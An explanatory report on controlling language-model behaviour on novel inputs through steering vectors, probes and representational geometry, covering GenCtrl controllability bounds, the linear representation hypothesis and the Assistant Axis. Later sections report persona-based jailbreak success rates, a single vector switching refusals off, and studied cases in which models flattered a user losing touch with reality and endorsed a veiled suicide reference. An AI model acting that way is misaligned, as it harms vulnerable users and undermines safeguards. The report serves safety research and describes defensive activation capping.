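# Controlling neural network behaviour on novel inputs, and whether representational geometry can help

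## Activations, steering vectors and unfamiliar inputs

A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers that a training procedure has adjusted over many examples. Nobody writes rules for what it should do with a given input, so developers control it indirectly, by choosing the training data, wording the instructions that accompany an input, or altering the network's internal states while it runs. They test these controls on a finite set of inputs, but users will supply others, some unlike any the developers tested. Controlling behaviour on novel inputs means making the controls work on those inputs too.

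Some researchers think that the arrangement of those internal states, called the network's representational geometry, can help. If developers knew how the states for different inputs lie relative to one another, they might be able to predict which unfamiliar inputs a control will work on. Most of the work on this idea concerns language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

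### From text to a next-token probability

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It first looks up a list of numbers for each token. *Week 2*, a Northeastern University course page on steering, gives the typical length of this list as 768 to 12,288 numbers. A stack of layers then changes each list in turn, and the list at a given token's position after a given layer is called an activation. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

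In a transformer, the dominant design, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that the activation at "bank" can differ between a text about rivers and a text about loans. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position separately. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out how both parts add to what is already there:

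activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

After forty layers, the activation is the token's original list plus eighty further lists. This additive design makes steering easy. A researcher can add her own list just as each layer does, and the later layers process the sum like any other activation. The formula leaves out the rescaling of the activation before each part works on it. Because of this rescaling, the same added list has less effect when the activation's own numbers are large.

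After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Even at this last and simplest step, equal increases in a score do not produce equal changes in behaviour. If only three tokens were possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. As the second score rose one point at a time, its probability would rise from 24% to 47%, then 71%, then 87%.

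### Making and adding a steering vector

To make a steering vector, researchers collect inputs with and without some trait, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. An invented model with two numbers per activation is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Sentence | Tone | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Close the door." | blunt | (1, 1) |
| "Send me the file." | blunt | (2, 2) |
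| "Could you please close the door?" | polite | (4, 2) |
| "Would you mind sending me the file?" | polite | (5, 3) |

The activations for the blunt sentences average (1.5, 1.5), and those for the polite ones average (4.5, 2.5). Subtracting the blunt average from the polite one gives the steering vector *v* = (3, 1). To apply it, the researcher picks a strength λ and adds λ*v* to an activation *h* while the model runs.

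A fifth sentence, "Move your car.", has the activation (1, 2). Adding the steering vector at strength 0.5 gives (2.5, 2.5), about midway between the two groups. Strength 1 gives (4, 3), which is among the polite sentences. Strength 2 gives (7, 4), which is farther out than any sentence in the table. What the model will write from there depends on its later layers, and the four examples don't show what that will be.

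Real procedures follow the same steps but choose the examples more carefully. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced a version based on multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once ending in the answer letter that shows the desired behaviour and once ending in the letter that shows its opposite, and the researchers record the activation at that letter. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) follows this protocol and randomises which letter stands for the behaviour, since otherwise the vector might just push the model towards "A". It adds the vector at the last token position of one layer and measures behaviour over a range of strengths.

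The shuffling guards against one instance of a wider weakness. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the intended concept, and the average difference includes all of these. The polite sentences in the table, for example, are also longer. If the second number in each activation tracks length, then *v* is three parts politeness and one part length, and these four sentences are not enough to separate the two. The length component might never show on similar requests, but it could matter a good deal on an input where length and politeness don't go together.

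### Reading a property and causing it

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. The vector *v* can serve as one. Multiplying each activation by *v*, number by number, and adding the products gives scores of 4 and 8 for the blunt sentences and 14 and 18 for the polite ones, so a cut-off at 11 sorts all four correctly. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) similarly projects activations onto the line through the two averages to examine how cleanly the groups separate.

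"Move your car." scores 5 on this probe. Steering at strengths 0.5, 1 and 2 raises the score to 10, 15 and 25. Each unit of strength adds 3² + 1² = 10 to the score, whatever the model goes on to write. A higher score therefore shows that the steering vector was added, but it isn't evidence that the reply is more polite.

Even without steering, being able to read a property from a model's activations does not show that the property affects the model's behaviour. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to researchers training the probe separately, after the model has been trained. The probe's accuracy therefore shows a correlation between activations and a property, but not whether the model uses that property. He describes an experiment in which models were trained on data where a property never varied, so it could not have helped with the task, yet probes could still recover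 it. A probe may also succeed without detecting the property itself. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that seems to find grammatical categories in the activations but may only be recognising particular words and relying on the categories those words usually have.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out what information it uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a truth probe this way on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They broke the activations into components with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They then ranked the components twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to it. Removing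 components that ranked high on both lists (shared components) flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe (probe-only components) flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only components moved the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones. When the researchers ranked components on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap in flipped answers shrank to 12% for shared components and 8.5% for probe-only ones, so the probe-only components did have a weak effect on the model's answers.

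The layer where a probe works best can be the wrong layer to steer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in a vision model that counts objects, swapping the middle-layer activations flipped the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but swapping those activations no longer affected the answer.

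### Distances, directions and curves

In neuroscience, *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) defines "representational geometry" by the table of distances between the activity patterns that different stimuli produce. The paper contrasts this with topology, which keeps only which patterns are neighbours. In the four-sentence example, the two blunt requests are 1.4 apart, as are the two polite ones, and each request is 3.2 from its counterpart in the other tone.

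The distances between points determine a shape but not its orientation. Rotating the whole picture by ninety degrees leaves every distance the same, but the vector from blunt to polite becomes (−1, 3). Steering therefore requires directions as well as distances. If a concept lies along a straight line, one direction is enough, because moving along it changes how much of the concept is present.

Some concepts do not lie that way. The standard picture is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two language models, place the seven days around a ring in calendar order. The ring appears in a two-dimensional slice of the activation space. A further direction, which they call intensity, changes the ring's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Goodfire's *The World Inside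 Neural Networks* offers an explanation for the similar ring of months: neighbouring months turn up in similar contexts, and training pushes the model to capture that regularity. (Goodfire is a company that builds interpretability tools and has a stake in geometry proving useful.)

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a ring of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, days two steps apart 1.56, and days three steps apart 1.95. Linear steering from Monday to Thursday follows a straight line whose halfway point is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. Manifold steering follows the ring, so its halfway point lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, here one that researchers fit through the activations. Researchers disagree about whether the stretches between days represent anything in the model. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026)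 argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

Engels and colleagues accept that the ring is linear in one sense, because it lies in a flat plane and a linear probe with two outputs can read off a day's position. But there is no single direction along which the days get steadily later in the week.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

An input can be new in several ways, and a control may survive one of them and fail on another.

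The mildest kind of unfamiliar input puts something familiar in new wording or a new context, such as a request in a legal letter when all the test requests came from office emails. Gupta and colleagues measured how context affects activations for the weekdays in ordinary web text. Activations for the same day scattered widely, by 0.65 of the ring's radius. When the researchers put all seven days after the same preceding words, they found that the words mostly shifted the seven together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 of the radius.

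A shift shared by all activations affects steering and probing differently. Suppose that in legal letters, every activation in the example shifts by (−3, 1). The polite sentences now sit at (1, 3) and (2, 4), with scores of 6 and 10. Both fall below the probe's cut-off of 11, so the probe classifies them as blunt. The difference between the polite and blunt averages is still (3, 1), so judged by geometry alone, the steering vector is as good as before.

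An input may also contain a new value of a known concept, as when a developer fits a control on some days of the week and applies it to the rest. On the idealised ring, adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday moves one day forward only if the starting point is Monday. Adding it to Thursday gives a point whose distance from the centre is 1.76 times the ring's radius, and which is closer to Wednesday than to Friday. The same procedure would have worked for a concept that lies along a straight line.

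Steering vectors can also fail on new combinations of known concepts. Suppose a developer has fitted a politeness vector on requests and has studied refusals, but has never steered a refusal. If the activations of polite refusals differ from those of blunt ones by (3, 1), as they do for requests, the vector will work on refusals too. If they differ by (0, 3), adding (3, 1) to a blunt refusal won't give the activation of a polite one, and the developer couldn't have predicted this from the data on requests.

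The last kind of novel input involves a structure that was absent from the model's training data, such as an invented calendar with eight days and made-up names, explained in the prompt. Legal letters, Saturdays and polite refusals were presumably all in the training data, and are new only to the person who fitted the control. The model has no existing arrangement of the eight invented days for anyone to measure beforehand, and any arrangement it forms must come from the prompt. Real inputs can be new in more than one of these ways.

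All four cases test the same assumption, that a control fitted on known inputs will also work on new ones. Let *F* be everything the model does after the layer where the vector *v* is added. For a small strength λ, the output *F*(*h* + λ*v*) is roughly *F*(*h*) plus λ times the rate at which *F* changes along *v*. That rate depends on *h*, the activation before the vector is added. Testing shows that the rate was favourable, at least on average, around the activations the developer had. A new input has a different activation. There, the direction may no longer carry the same meaning, the later layers may respond to it differently, or adding the same vector may move the activation into a region those layers do not handle well. What must be true of the new input's activation, and of the later layers, for the control to work?

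## What controllable behaviour on novel inputs would require

Whether a control works on a new input depends partly on what its developer counts as working. Suppose she wants a model to write at a chosen level of formality. A reply at the right level is a success. She would be less pleased if the same request failed after one opening message in five, if asking for slightly more formality produced something like a legal notice, or if the formal reply came out twice as long. Control that she could rely on would have to meet at least five requirements:

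1. The wanted behaviour is reachable from the new input, meaning that some permitted control produces it.
2. The same means of control works from nearly every starting input.
3. The effect is calibrated, so that its size matches the size of the control.
4. Other behaviour stays as it was.
5. The developer gets a warning when an input lies outside the range she tested.

The first three requirements come from *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for measuring how controllable a generative model is. They criticise existing methods, from prompting to steering, for taking all three for granted. This report adds the last two because a control could meet the first three in every test and still change something the developer never measured, or fail on a kind of input they never sampled.

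### Which outputs a prompt can reach

GenCtrl borrows its definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to drive a system such as an aircraft into a wanted state. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) were, as far as they knew, the first to define control formally for language models. They argued that a user's prompts can bring a well-trained chatbot into any state, provided that only "meaningful" sentences count, meaning sentences that someone could have assembled from text on the internet. They conceded that gibberish puts a model outside its training distribution, where nobody can predict what states it can reach, so their theory left out the most unfamiliar inputs.

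Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, dropped this restriction and measured reach directly. They searched for short prompts that would make a model produce a chosen next token when placed in front of a Wikipedia passage. With prompts of at most ten tokens, they could produce the passage's actual next token in over 97% of cases on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They reached the 75 tokens that were already most likely at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets from the whole range of likelihoods, the figure for Falcon-7b fell to 46%. However, a few of the least likely tokens became the most likely one after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

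A search can miss prompts that would work, so these percentages are lower bounds. Bhargava and colleagues proved an upper bound for a single attention layer. The layer's output is the sum of a part from the prompt and a part from the fixed text. The fixed text's part may have a component that points away from the desired output, which the prompt has to cancel, and longer prompts can cancel more. If the size of that component exceeds *k*γ, where *k* is the number of prompt tokens and γ depends on the layer's weights and the size of its inputs, no prompt of *k* tokens can succeed. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a later survey, also uses prompt searches for the lower bound and this theorem for the upper bound. The theorem does not cover a whole model, which has many attention layers with other computations between them.

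In these experiments, the algorithm searched for a separate prompt for each passage and was given the target beforehand. The results are therefore relevant to the first requirement, but they are not evidence that one prompt, or one rule for choosing prompts, would work on a passage the algorithm had never processed.

### From one starting input to nearly all

Cheng and colleagues treat a conversation as a system under control. It begins with a starting input *x*₀. On each turn the user applies a control from a permitted set *U*, which could contain prompts or steering vectors, and the model replies. A fixed measuring function then converts the reply into a value *y*, such as a formality score. They define three sets of values:

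- The **reachable set** R(*x*₀, *U*, *t*) contains every *y* that some sequence of *t* controls from *U* can produce from the starting input *x*₀.
- The **controllable set** contains every *y* that is reachable from all starting inputs. It is the intersection of their reachable sets.
- The **α-controllable set** contains every *y* that is reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting inputs.

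In their example, a conversation can start in four ways (with nothing, "Hi", "Hello" or "Hey"), and the user asks for a sentence of some length between 1 and 10. If lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from exactly three of the four starts, none of them is in the controllable set, but all four are in the α-controllable set for α = 0.25.

These definitions require only that some control exists for each starting input, and that control can differ between inputs. A formality of 0.3 counts as controllable even if the user must request 0.3 after one opening and 0.6 after another to get it. A developer with a new input would then know that a suitable request exists, but not which one it is. Calibration removes this difficulty because a request for 0.3 gives about 0.3 after every opening, so she can make the same request each time.

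Nobody can try every control from every starting input, so GenCtrl estimates the sets by sampling. It divides the possible values into *N* bins. Formality, for example, runs from 0 to 1, so bins 0.1 wide give *N* = 10. It then draws *k* starting inputs at random, tries *m* random controls on each, and keeps the bins reached from every starting input. Two bounds give the sample sizes needed.

The first bound concerns the samples from one starting input:

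*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(δ_R/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the smallest share of random controls that must land in a bin for the bin to count as reachable, and δ_R is the accepted risk of missing such a bin. One sample misses a bin with share *p* with probability 1 − *p*, and all *m* samples miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. With *N* bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most *N*(1 − *p*)^*m*. Requiring this to be at most δ_R and solving for *m* gives the second term in the bound. The first term is needed because *m* samples can fill at most *m* bins.

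The second bound concerns the number of starting inputs:

*k* ≥ log(εδ_C) / log(1 − α)

A bin reachable from less than 1 − α of starting inputs survives *k* random ones with probability below (1 − α)^*k*. The developer tolerates a total weight ε of wrongly surviving bins and accepts a risk δ_C of exceeding it. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this weight exceeds ε is at most its average divided by ε, so it is enough for (1 − α)^*k*/ε to be at most δ_C. Confidence in the whole estimate is then at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^*k*.

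If α = 0.1 and both ε and δ_C are 0.05, the second bound gives log(0.0025)/log(0.9) = 56.9, so the developer needs 57 starting inputs. With *N* = 10, *p* = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.0005, the first bound gives log(0.00005)/log(0.95) = 193.1, so the developer needs 194 samples from each starting input. The total is 57 × 194 = 11,058 conversations, and the overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.9995^57, or about 92%.

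The risk for each reachable set is as low as 0.0005 because the estimate is sound only if all 57 sets are right. Had the developer accepted a 5% risk for each, the chance that all 57 were right could have been as low as 0.95^57, or about 5%. She would have saved less than half of the work, since each starting input would still have needed 104 samples. Cheng and colleagues tested the figure of 104 on Google's Gemma3-4B by repeating the procedure 200 times, and found that about 40 samples would have been enough. The bound is cautious because it assumes nothing about the model.

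Tolerating fewer failures is much more demanding. The table keeps ε, δ_C, *N* and *p* unchanged and lowers δ_R to keep overall confidence at 92%.

| Share of starting inputs that may fail (α) | Starting inputs (*k*) | Samples from each (*m*) | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 194 | 11,058 |
| 1% | 597 | 238 | 142,086 |
| 0.1% | 5,989 | 283 | 1,694,887 |

Cheng and colleagues write that the estimate always contains the whole α-controllable set, but this seems wrong for values that are unreachable from a few starting inputs. In the example with four greetings, the procedure discards a length as soon as it draws the one start from which that length is unreachable. For α = 0.25 the bound requires 21 draws, so the procedure would keep a given length with probability 0.75^21, or about 0.2%. It would almost always return none of the four lengths, though all of them belong in the α-controllable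 set. A large estimated set is therefore good evidence of control, but a small one might be due to just a few starting inputs from which some values are unreachable.

### Formality in three small language models

The main GenCtrl experiment asked models to write a very short "story" at a given formality. Mistral-7B generated the opening messages. GenCtrl drew the requested formality at random between 0 and 1 and measured the story's formality with a separate neural network. After a miss, the model received its score, the target and an instruction to try again, for up to five turns. The first request included no examples in the 0-shot condition and five example sentences in the 5-shot condition, at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% formality.

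With no examples, none of the three models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) became fully controllable within five turns, and all of them tended to produce formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. For the two successful models, one turn with examples covered more of the range than five turns of feedback without them, whereas for SmolLM3-3B the five turns of feedback covered more.

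Qwen3-4B was also the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09 in the 5-shot condition. Cheng and colleagues observe that it generally copied the nearest example and changed a few words, which may explain its accuracy. Asked for 25.65% formality, for instance, it adapted the 25% example, a sentence about being tired, into one about being tired of the weather. This scored 12.27%, and a second attempt scored 25.24%. This strategy is reasonable when an example is close to the target, but it gives little reason to expect the same accuracy for a style unlike any of the examples.

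Feedback often failed to bring the models closer to the target, and they overshot even when they could see both the target and their current score. When the target was 96.31%, Qwen3-4B began at 99.72%. It spent the remaining turns rewording one sentence about proceeding to a designated location, changing "at once" to "immediately" and then to "without delay", and never scored below 99.6%.

Across Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, again with no examples, the controllable set kept growing with size, but most of the improvement in calibration came among the smallest models. The 14B model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Text of random formality would miss by 1/3, and a model that always wrote at 0.5, whatever the request, would miss by 0.25. The 14B model's output did rise and fall with the request, but its average error was no smaller than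 if it had always written at 0.5.

These are small models. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* notes that the study left out the frontier models many people use every day, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The error of 0.25 may be weak evidence about such systems. The variation between tasks is harder to dismiss, because it shows that success on one task is a poor predictor of success on another. Gemma3-4B did well on formality but was not fully controllable when simply asked for an even or an odd number. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number, but it was not controllable on that task either, because its performance depended on the opening message. Averaging over starting inputs hides this kind of failure, and could do the same for a steering vector whose effect varies from input to input.

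### Object counts and positions in images

The image experiments show that a control can have reach and still be poorly calibrated. Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for between 0 and 20 objects of one kind on a white background, repeated this for 80 kinds, and counted the results with an automatic detector. The best model, FLUX-s, produced more objects when asked for more, with a median correlation above 0.9 between the number requested and the number produced, but it was still off by a median of 3.52 objects. Results differed a great deal between kinds of object, so a developer who had tested the request on one kind could not have assumed that it would work on another.

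Position was harder to control. When prompted to put an object in one of the four corners or in the centre, the models tended to put it in the centre. FLUX-s could place objects in all five positions, but it often used the wrong one.

Colour saturation gave the most extreme result. FLUX-s and another generator, SDXL, could produce images across the whole range of saturation, so they met the requirement of reach. But the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. The requested value therefore gave users almost no control, though they could still get a pale image by generating many and picking one.

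### Keeping other behaviour as it was

A model that hit every formality target but doubled the length of its replies would appear perfectly controlled in an experiment that measured only formality. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) separates such side effects from errors in hitting the target. It represents a text as a point whose coordinates are its measured attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1, and a request as a move from one point to another. The paper calls error along the requested direction miscalibration and divides it by the distance requested. It calls error at right angles to that direction a side effect and divides it by the distance the text actually moved.

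Suppose a text has formality 0.3 and length 0.5, and a user wants formality 0.7 at the same length. The model returns a text with formality 0.6 and length 0.8. Formality rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Length also rose by 0.3, which the user didn't request. The total distance moved is 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71.

Chang and colleagues found a similar score in practice. They gave models 2,048 rewriting tasks that asked for changes to three of four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Llama3.3-70B had the lowest side effects, with a median score of 0.718, which means it moved a text slightly farther in unrequested directions than in the requested one. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects stayed high. Telling a model not to change anything else did not solve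 the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the one nearest the goal did help, which suggests that the models could produce better rewrites but did not do so reliably from a single request. Further training on the task reduced the errors but did not eliminate side effects.

In principle, GenCtrl can also check for side effects, because its measured value can combine several attributes, but this requires more samples. Ten bins for formality and ten for length make a hundred combinations. If replies were spread evenly over them, each combination would account for only 1% of samples, so *p* would have to fall from 0.05 to 0.01. In the earlier example, this would raise *m* from 194 to 1,215. The developer would still learn nothing about attributes she had not thought to measure.

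### Where the guarantee stops

As Cheng and colleagues state explicitly, the main limit of their guarantee is that it holds only for the distribution of starting inputs, the distribution of controls and the measuring function that the developer chose. The 57 starting inputs in the worked example therefore support a conclusion only about further inputs drawn in the same way from the same source. If that source was office emails, for example, the conclusion doesn't extend to legal letters.

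Rare inputs are a problem even when the source contains them. If legal letters made up 1% of the source, a sample of 57 would include none more than half of the time. And with α = 0.1, control could fail on every legal letter without contradicting the guarantee, which allows failure on up to a tenth of starting inputs. Unusual inputs are the sort that could fail together in this way. More sampling from the same source can lower α, and the table shows how much is needed, but no amount will cover inputs that the source does not contain.

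For simpler systems, there are guarantees that still hold when the distribution changes. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) bounds how much worse a controller can perform when real conditions differ from those in training. The bound depends on how strongly the controlled system can amplify a disturbance and on the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of conditions. This is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The calculation is tractable for linear systems whose rules do not change over time.

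A comparable guarantee for a language model would need both ingredients. The first is a measure of distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that is related to how the model will behave, and distance between activations is a natural candidate. The second is a limit on how much the model's later layers can amplify a difference between two activations. This limit would have to hold for new inputs as well as tested ones.

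Without such a guarantee, the developer has to rely on the fifth requirement, a warning. Only a warning could protect her when the other four requirements fail, because she could then withhold the reply or pass it to a person. The warning should track whether the control is likely to fail rather than whether the input is new. The steering vector worked as well as before despite the shift in the legal letters, so an alarm based on distance from the tested activations could have gone off needlessly. On the ring of weekdays, an alarm that checked only the distance from the centre would have missed the failure on Thursday of the vector from Monday to Tuesday. Experiments would have to test whether other measurements of geometry do better, counting both missed failures and false alarms.

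## The view that behaviour is controlled along single directions

Control on novel inputs would be much easier if each trait had the same direction in activation space in every context. A developer who found the politeness direction in office emails could then use it on legal letters and refusals as well. Many researchers who steer models assume something close to this, which they call the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, and its intensity corresponds to distance along that direction.

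Written out, the hypothesis treats an activation as a sum:

activation = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + *x*₃*W*₃ + …

Each *W* is the direction of one concept, and the matching *x* is that concept's intensity in the current input. Adding a multiple of *W*₁ raises the first concept's intensity and leaves the other terms unchanged.

### What counts as linear

The idea became famous through word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, because "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one benchmark but fewer than 30% on a larger and broader one.

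Lee and colleagues distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version is that networks represent all the features they use as directions, and the weak version is that they represent some features this way. They count the ring-shaped representation of weekdays as a counterexample to the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that a feature not represented as a direction wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify one model, one layer, one feature and one distribution of inputs in every claim.

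A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which feature it is trained to read. OthelloGPT is a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers instead trained probes to read whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

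Whether the weekday ring is a counterexample depends on what "linear" means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah argues that the important properties are that features combine by addition and that a feature grows stronger as its activation scales up. Neither property requires a feature to be one-dimensional. On the ring, each day can have its own ray from the centre, with points farther out representing that day more strongly. A fixed vector could therefore represent "Wednesday", even though none represents "one day later". On Olah's account, a developer with a single predefined property in mind can still expect it to have a direction.

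### Why one vector should work in every context

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a definition that makes the expectation of carry-over exact. Take two inputs that differ in one concept only, such as a blunt and a polite version of the same sentence. The concept has a linear representation if there is a fixed vector *u* of length 1 such that, for every setting of all the other concepts,

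representation with the concept − representation without it = α*u*, where α > 0

This rules out the earlier case in which politeness was a shift of (3, 1) for requests but (0, 3) for refusals. The shift for refusals could be (3, 1) or (6, 2), so a vector fitted on requests would move refusals in the right direction.

However, α can change with the context. If refusals in one context differ by (6, 2), adding (3, 1) covers only half the difference. This form of the hypothesis implies that the direction will carry over to new inputs, but not that the same α will work.

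A second assumption is that there is a way of measuring angles that makes the directions of concepts perpendicular if the concepts can vary independently, as politeness and language can. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the ideal this would allow, in which moving along one concept's direction does not affect the others. Experiments have found near-perpendicular directions for several pairs of concepts, but Lee and colleagues point out that even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions, so this is weak evidence.

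Models also seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be exactly perpendicular. The course page from Northeastern University explains that models have some interference between concepts that rarely occur together. This does little harm on the training data, but an unfamiliar input may be unfamiliar because it combines two such concepts.

The proofs that training favours linear structure apply to a model's final layer, but experiments usually find that steering works best in the middle layers. According to Lee and colleagues, nobody has explained why. They also describe a study of factual relations in which linear structure appeared for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. If this holds more generally, concepts that were rare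 in training are the least likely to have a usable direction.

The case for steering doesn't depend on the full hypothesis. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), which presents steering as a way of adapting models, relies on the weaker claim that approximately linear structure is stable and common enough for interventions to be reliable. That claim has to be judged by how well steering works in practice.

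### From persona vectors to the Assistant Axis

Steering can change a model's character. One vector can be enough to switch a chat model's refusals on or off. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) cites this result as an example of how little is sometimes needed to steer a model.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to character traits, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to make things up. According to the summary in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a persona vector is a direction extracted from a description of a trait. Developers can monitor the trait by measuring activations along the vector, or change it by steering. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to detect character changes caused by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset),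 and proposed steering the model during fine-tuning to prevent them.

Lu and colleagues used a similar method to study the default character of chat models, the helpful "Assistant", in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, they wrote five instructions to play the role and combined each with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They used a second language model to judge whether each answer expressed the role, discarded those that didn't, and averaged the middle-layer activations over the rest to get the role's vector.

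They then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. In all three models, the direction of greatest variation ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. Roles fell in similar places along it in each model, with correlations above 0.92 between models. The default Assistant was 3% of the way in from one end of this direction, but at least 27% of the way in on each of the next nine.

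The Assistant Axis is an ordinary steering vector, computed as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average activation for roles the model fully played. Steering away from the Assistant made models more willing to take on other identities. When told that it was a debugger and asked for its name, Qwen normally answered "Qwen", but under steering it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical prose.

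Steering towards the Assistant reduced the success of persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to answer harmful requests by giving it a character who would comply. Without steering, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The same requests without a jailbreak produced harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time.

### Drift in long conversations

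The role vectors came from answers to single questions, which the models gave under explicit instructions to play a part. Lu and colleagues then measured the models' positions along the axis in conversations of up to 15 turns, with no such instructions. Other language models played the users, in 100 conversations on each of four topics. All three models stayed close to the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

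This movement was less gradual than the word "drift" suggests. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept models near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away.

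A reply's position on the axis also partly predicted later behaviour. Lu and colleagues had models play various roles for one turn and then asked a harmful question. The farther the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Harmful replies very rarely followed replies at the Assistant end. The axis was less predictive far from that end. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally distant from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

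### Capping movement along the axis

Adding the axis to every activation would push the model even when it was already behaving normally. Lu and colleagues instead set a minimum. At each chosen layer, they changed the activation *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is the minimum allowed position. Suppose τ is 10. An activation at position 12 stays where it is, because min(2, 0) = 0. An activation at position 6 gives min(−4, 0) = −4, so the formula adds 4*v* and moves it to 10. Lu and colleagues call this activation capping.

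They set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-playing data, which was roughly the Assistant's average. Many ordinary replies must fall somewhat below that average, so the cap probably alters normal behaviour too. Still, capping at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

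The jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time without the method, so a 60% reduction still leaves them working about 26% to 35% of the time. The 60% figure is also probably somewhat too high, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on these same jailbreaks and tests.

The conversations give better evidence about unfamiliar inputs. In one, a user who believed they were awakening an AI mentioned that their family was worried, and Qwen assured them that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama endorsed a user's veiled reference to suicide. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour, and Llama identified the signs of serious distress. These inputs were quite unlike the role-playing questions used to derive the axis. But they were a few selected cases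 with simulated users, and the researchers had used them to check the capping setting they had chosen.

Lu and colleagues call the assumption of a single linear direction "likely flawed" and don't claim that the axis captures everything about the Assistant. They did not test frontier models or models with reasoning training.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

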